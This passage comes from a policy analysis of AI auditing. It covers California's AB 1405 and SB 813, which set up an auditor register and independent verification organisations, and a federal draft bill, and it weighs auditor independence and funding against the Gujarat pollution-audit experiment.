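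The exception for legally privileged material deserves more suspicion. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers and often the work done to help them. Companies commonly bring in lawyers after an incident, as OpenAI did when it hired CrowdStrike to assist its legal team after the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator might see internal messages about who ignored a warning, then learn that the company considers them privileged. Anthropic could withhold the evidence for an unfavourable finding and still keep its promise not to remove such findings. An outside arbitrator of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could decide disputed cuts, including whether the company was using privilege to hide an embarrassing fact.

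## California's single register for every kind of AI auditor

Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to have an audit. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and sets rules for their independence. Under SB 813, the state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that have shown they can assess the risks of AI. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits of frontier developers but has no official who approves the auditors.

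### One definition for very different audits

Both laws apply to a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines this as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" put in place for an AI system or model, if they are "necessary for compliance with state law".

Any state law counts, so an employer's checks for discrimination in its hiring software could qualify. So could a chatbot operator's procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, or a large frontier developer's safety framework, each required by a separate 2025 law. The same register may list a statistician who audits hiring software and a team that checks safeguards against biological weapons.

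A company looking for an auditor will need some way to tell the candidates apart. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version of the bill, which required auditors to list their qualifications, their procedures and the types of system they audit. The final law also has the state publish information from each auditor, and the register will be much more useful if this includes the auditor's specialities.

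The bill's original definition covered only audits that a state statute required. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) noted that California had no such requirements at the time, so nobody would have needed to register. The final definition also includes audits that companies commission voluntarily.

People who test a company's AI system without its invitation probably don't need to register. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts a covered audit on behalf of a third party. ProPublica and the Gender Shades team had no client, and they measured a system's results, not a company's internal controls. It is less clear whether a university would have to register if a campaign group hired it to test whether an employer's software broke the state's discrimination law. The state could settle such cases by regulation.

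### What registered auditors must do

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official summary of the law. Auditors must refuse an audit if they have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, and they must give the company a signed report stating that they followed the law.

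Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors are not allowed to punish their employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing.

The 2025 versions had a stricter rule on jobs. They barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final wording, an auditor could ask a company for a job days after finishing its audit. One argument for relaxing the rule is that many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. But an auditor who hopes to work for a company later may be lenient during the audit, well before any job negotiations begin.

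Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. The state accountancy board already supervises them and must investigate if the agency finds that one has broken the new law. This avoids duplication, but if accounting firms dominate the market, as they did for the European Union's platform audits, most auditors will answer mainly to a board whose expertise is in company accounts.

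IVO status is a further, optional step. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, and they must consider an applicant's technical staff, independence and ability to assess risk. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding. These reports don't have to include audit findings, so accountability advocates will be able to learn who the auditors are and how they work, but may never see the results.

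### Audits remain voluntary

Under SB 813, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. Legislators had tried several times to require audits. An early version of the 2025 law on frontier models would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Lawmakers also removed audit requirements from bills on chatbots and on AI in health care. As of July 2026, the state had enacted no audit requirement for AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

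The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. It cited a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the auditing field "virtually non-existent" and asked for credentialed auditors, clear standards and legal consequences for misconduct. They wrote the letter to oppose AB 1405, even though the bill would supply part of what they asked for. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 1405, so her committee had reason to present the lack of rules as the main obstacle.

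The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, objected to any law that would create audits for private companies and preferred impact assessments. A register would not change the group's position, but it would make it harder to argue that auditors are unqualified.

California may still require audits. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether to place evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

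### How SB 813 changed

Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor promotes it alongside the legislator who introduced it. In Fathom's model, the government sets standards, licensed private bodies compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer for the checks in return for a reward. That reward changed from one version of the bill to the next.

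| Version | Role of the state | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The attorney general designates private bodies that certify AI | The court presumes that a certified company is not liable, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
| June 2026 | A seven-member commission sets standards for auditors | No special rule for audited companies |
| July 2026, as amended | The same commission, with two members chosen by the legislature | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
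| Final law | An agency sets criteria for designating IVOs | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and she sues the company. Under the 2025 version, a certified company would have had the presumption in its favour, and she would have needed evidence to overcome it. The company would have held most of that evidence. Under the final law, the company can tell the jury about its audit, and she can argue that the audit was narrow, out of date or badly done. She can also use an audit against the company if the audit identified the problem and the company did nothing.

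The final rule is much fairer to injured people, but its wording leaves two problems. First, "the fact that an audit has been performed" counts as relevant whether or not the system did well in it. Second, the audit must follow a standard "identified under this chapter". Legislators wrote that requirement when the bill still had a commission to publish standards. The agency now only has to identify existing standards while it develops its criteria for IVOs, so lawyers will probably argue about which standards qualify.

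The commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond what the law required. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the bill largely because a permanent body could keep such standards up to date. Encode, another safety group, worried that the governor would control the commission and persuaded the bill's author to let the legislature appoint two commissioners.

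The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the standards would be advisory or, in effect, binding. TechNet, a trade association, feared that companies would face conflicting rules, because Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes. The Chamber's point about expertise was reasonable, but the committee had suggested addressing it by having specialist working groups advise the commission.

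The final law keeps the working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety, but drops the commission. The commission would have had one seat for civil society and another for workers. The agency now only has to consult such groups "as appropriate", so fairness advocates, unlike safety experts, lost their guaranteed place.

### The federal version

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that also relies on IVOs. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go much further than California, but only for catastrophic risk. It defines that risk almost as Illinois does, so it would not require anyone to check hiring software for bias.

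A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license the IVOs. Every large frontier developer would have to hire one within a year and have an audit every six months. The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to disclose any important limit on that access. As in Illinois, it would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but it would also check whether the framework was good enough. It could therefore criticise a developer for setting its danger thresholds too high.

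"Good enough" would mean that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could apply this test and reach opposite conclusions, since they would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Under the draft, the Center would decide which methods are acceptable.

An IVO that concluded a developer was no longer safe enough would have seven days to tell the Center. If a developer's violation created an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the violation to the attorney general, also within seven days. Skipping an audit could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer would have to report how it responded to the auditor's recommendations, but the draft itself sets no penalty for rejecting them.

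Two provisions would trouble accountability advocates. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might see only the Center's summaries of findings across companies. And if a catastrophe happened, nobody could sue the IVO that had approved the model, except over death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, a small non-profit might never take on the work, because it could not survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe. But the immunity would also protect careless auditors, who would have little to fear beyond losing their licences.

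The audit rules would expire three years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed them, which leaves time for only four or five audits of each developer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, it could replace the Illinois audits.

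The draft has not become law. On 23 July its authors and other members introduced a shorter bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill keeps independent audits and sets different duties for developers of different sizes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

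### Could these schemes protect companies more than people?

Six days after Newsom signed the California laws, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, but adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and that people disagree about which risks matter.

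The federal draft is easier to criticize for neglecting common harms, because its definition excludes them. California's definition includes them, but an audit happens only if someone orders it. TechEquity Action, which supported AB 1405, told legislators that automated systems with error rates above 90% had affected people's access to unemployment benefits and health insurance. A covered audit might catch such errors, but a person who loses her benefits can't demand one. Companies are more likely to pay for audits that reassure investors or large customers, and these may examine quite different risks.

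California dropped the presumption against liability, which reduced the danger of protecting companies. Some danger remains, because a jury may be impressed to hear that a state-designated organisation examined the product, even though the agency must state on its website that it doesn't endorse any AI system.

Supporters had already made their case. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that companies can't be trusted to grade their own work and that governments can't keep up with the technology. It calls for the tester and the standard-setter to be separate bodies, and promises "legal clarity" to companies that volunteer. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy argued more modestly for AB 1405 in 2025, describing its rules as a starting point that should prevent the worst manipulation of audits.

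The modest argument fits the final laws better. Without a commission, the state no longer writes the standards, and organisations that want to become IVOs propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency can reject a weak proposal, but the tester and the standard-setter are no longer fully separate. Companies also get less legal protection than Fathom's model promised, so they have less reason to volunteer.

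### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out an obvious bribe, but an auditor that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the company, which can hire another auditor next year if it dislikes the conclusions, as X did in Europe.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

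About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff visited a random selection of factories soon after the auditors and repeated their measurements. In the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between factories), and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

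This is strong evidence, because chance decided which factories got the new system. It doesn't show which part of the system produced the benefit, since the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. A government that copied only one of them might benefit much less. The table shows how many of these three features the American schemes include.

| | Gujarat experiment | California | Federal draft |
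|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | A central fund | The company may pay | Left open, but IVOs must disclose their funding |
| Are results re-checked? | Yes, at random | The agency can investigate alleged violations | The Center can order another audit to confirm findings |
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |

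### How far the result applies to AI

Most AI auditing has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund the assessors.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed that governments pay for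 evaluators or arrange pooled funding. AI companies could easily afford to fund assessments, since even the $10 million contribution would cover several of the yearly audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more.

Re-checking is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the two readings. Audits of hiring software come closest to allowing this, because a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same records and would soon notice if the first had chosen rows selectively. There are also many employers and vendors, so a regulator could assign auditors at random and compare their results over time.

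Audits for catastrophic risk produce few numbers that anyone could re-check this way. If one team judges a company's safeguards adequate and another disagrees, both may be honest. A regulator could instead test the auditors, as researchers have done, by giving them a mix of sound models and models with planted flaws. But auditors still miss so many flaws that the regulator would struggle to tell whether an auditor was dishonest or limited by the methods.

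Random assignment also works badly when there are few developers and few teams able to audit them. A draw from California's register could send a specialist in hiring bias to inspect safeguards against biological weapons. To prevent that, the state would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of audit, and some lists might have only two or three names.

An AI company can also obstruct its auditor more easily than a factory can, because the auditor depends on the company for records and access to the model. If California changes how auditors of frontier models are paid, it would also need to give them a right of access like the one in the federal draft.

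The largest difference is that the factories had to be audited, and the regulator could close the worst polluters. That gave them a reason to clean up once the auditors began reporting honestly. In California, a company that expected an honest and unfavourable report could decline to be audited. Illinois, where audits become compulsory in 2028, would be a better place to try central payment and random assignment, but under its law each developer hires its own auditor.
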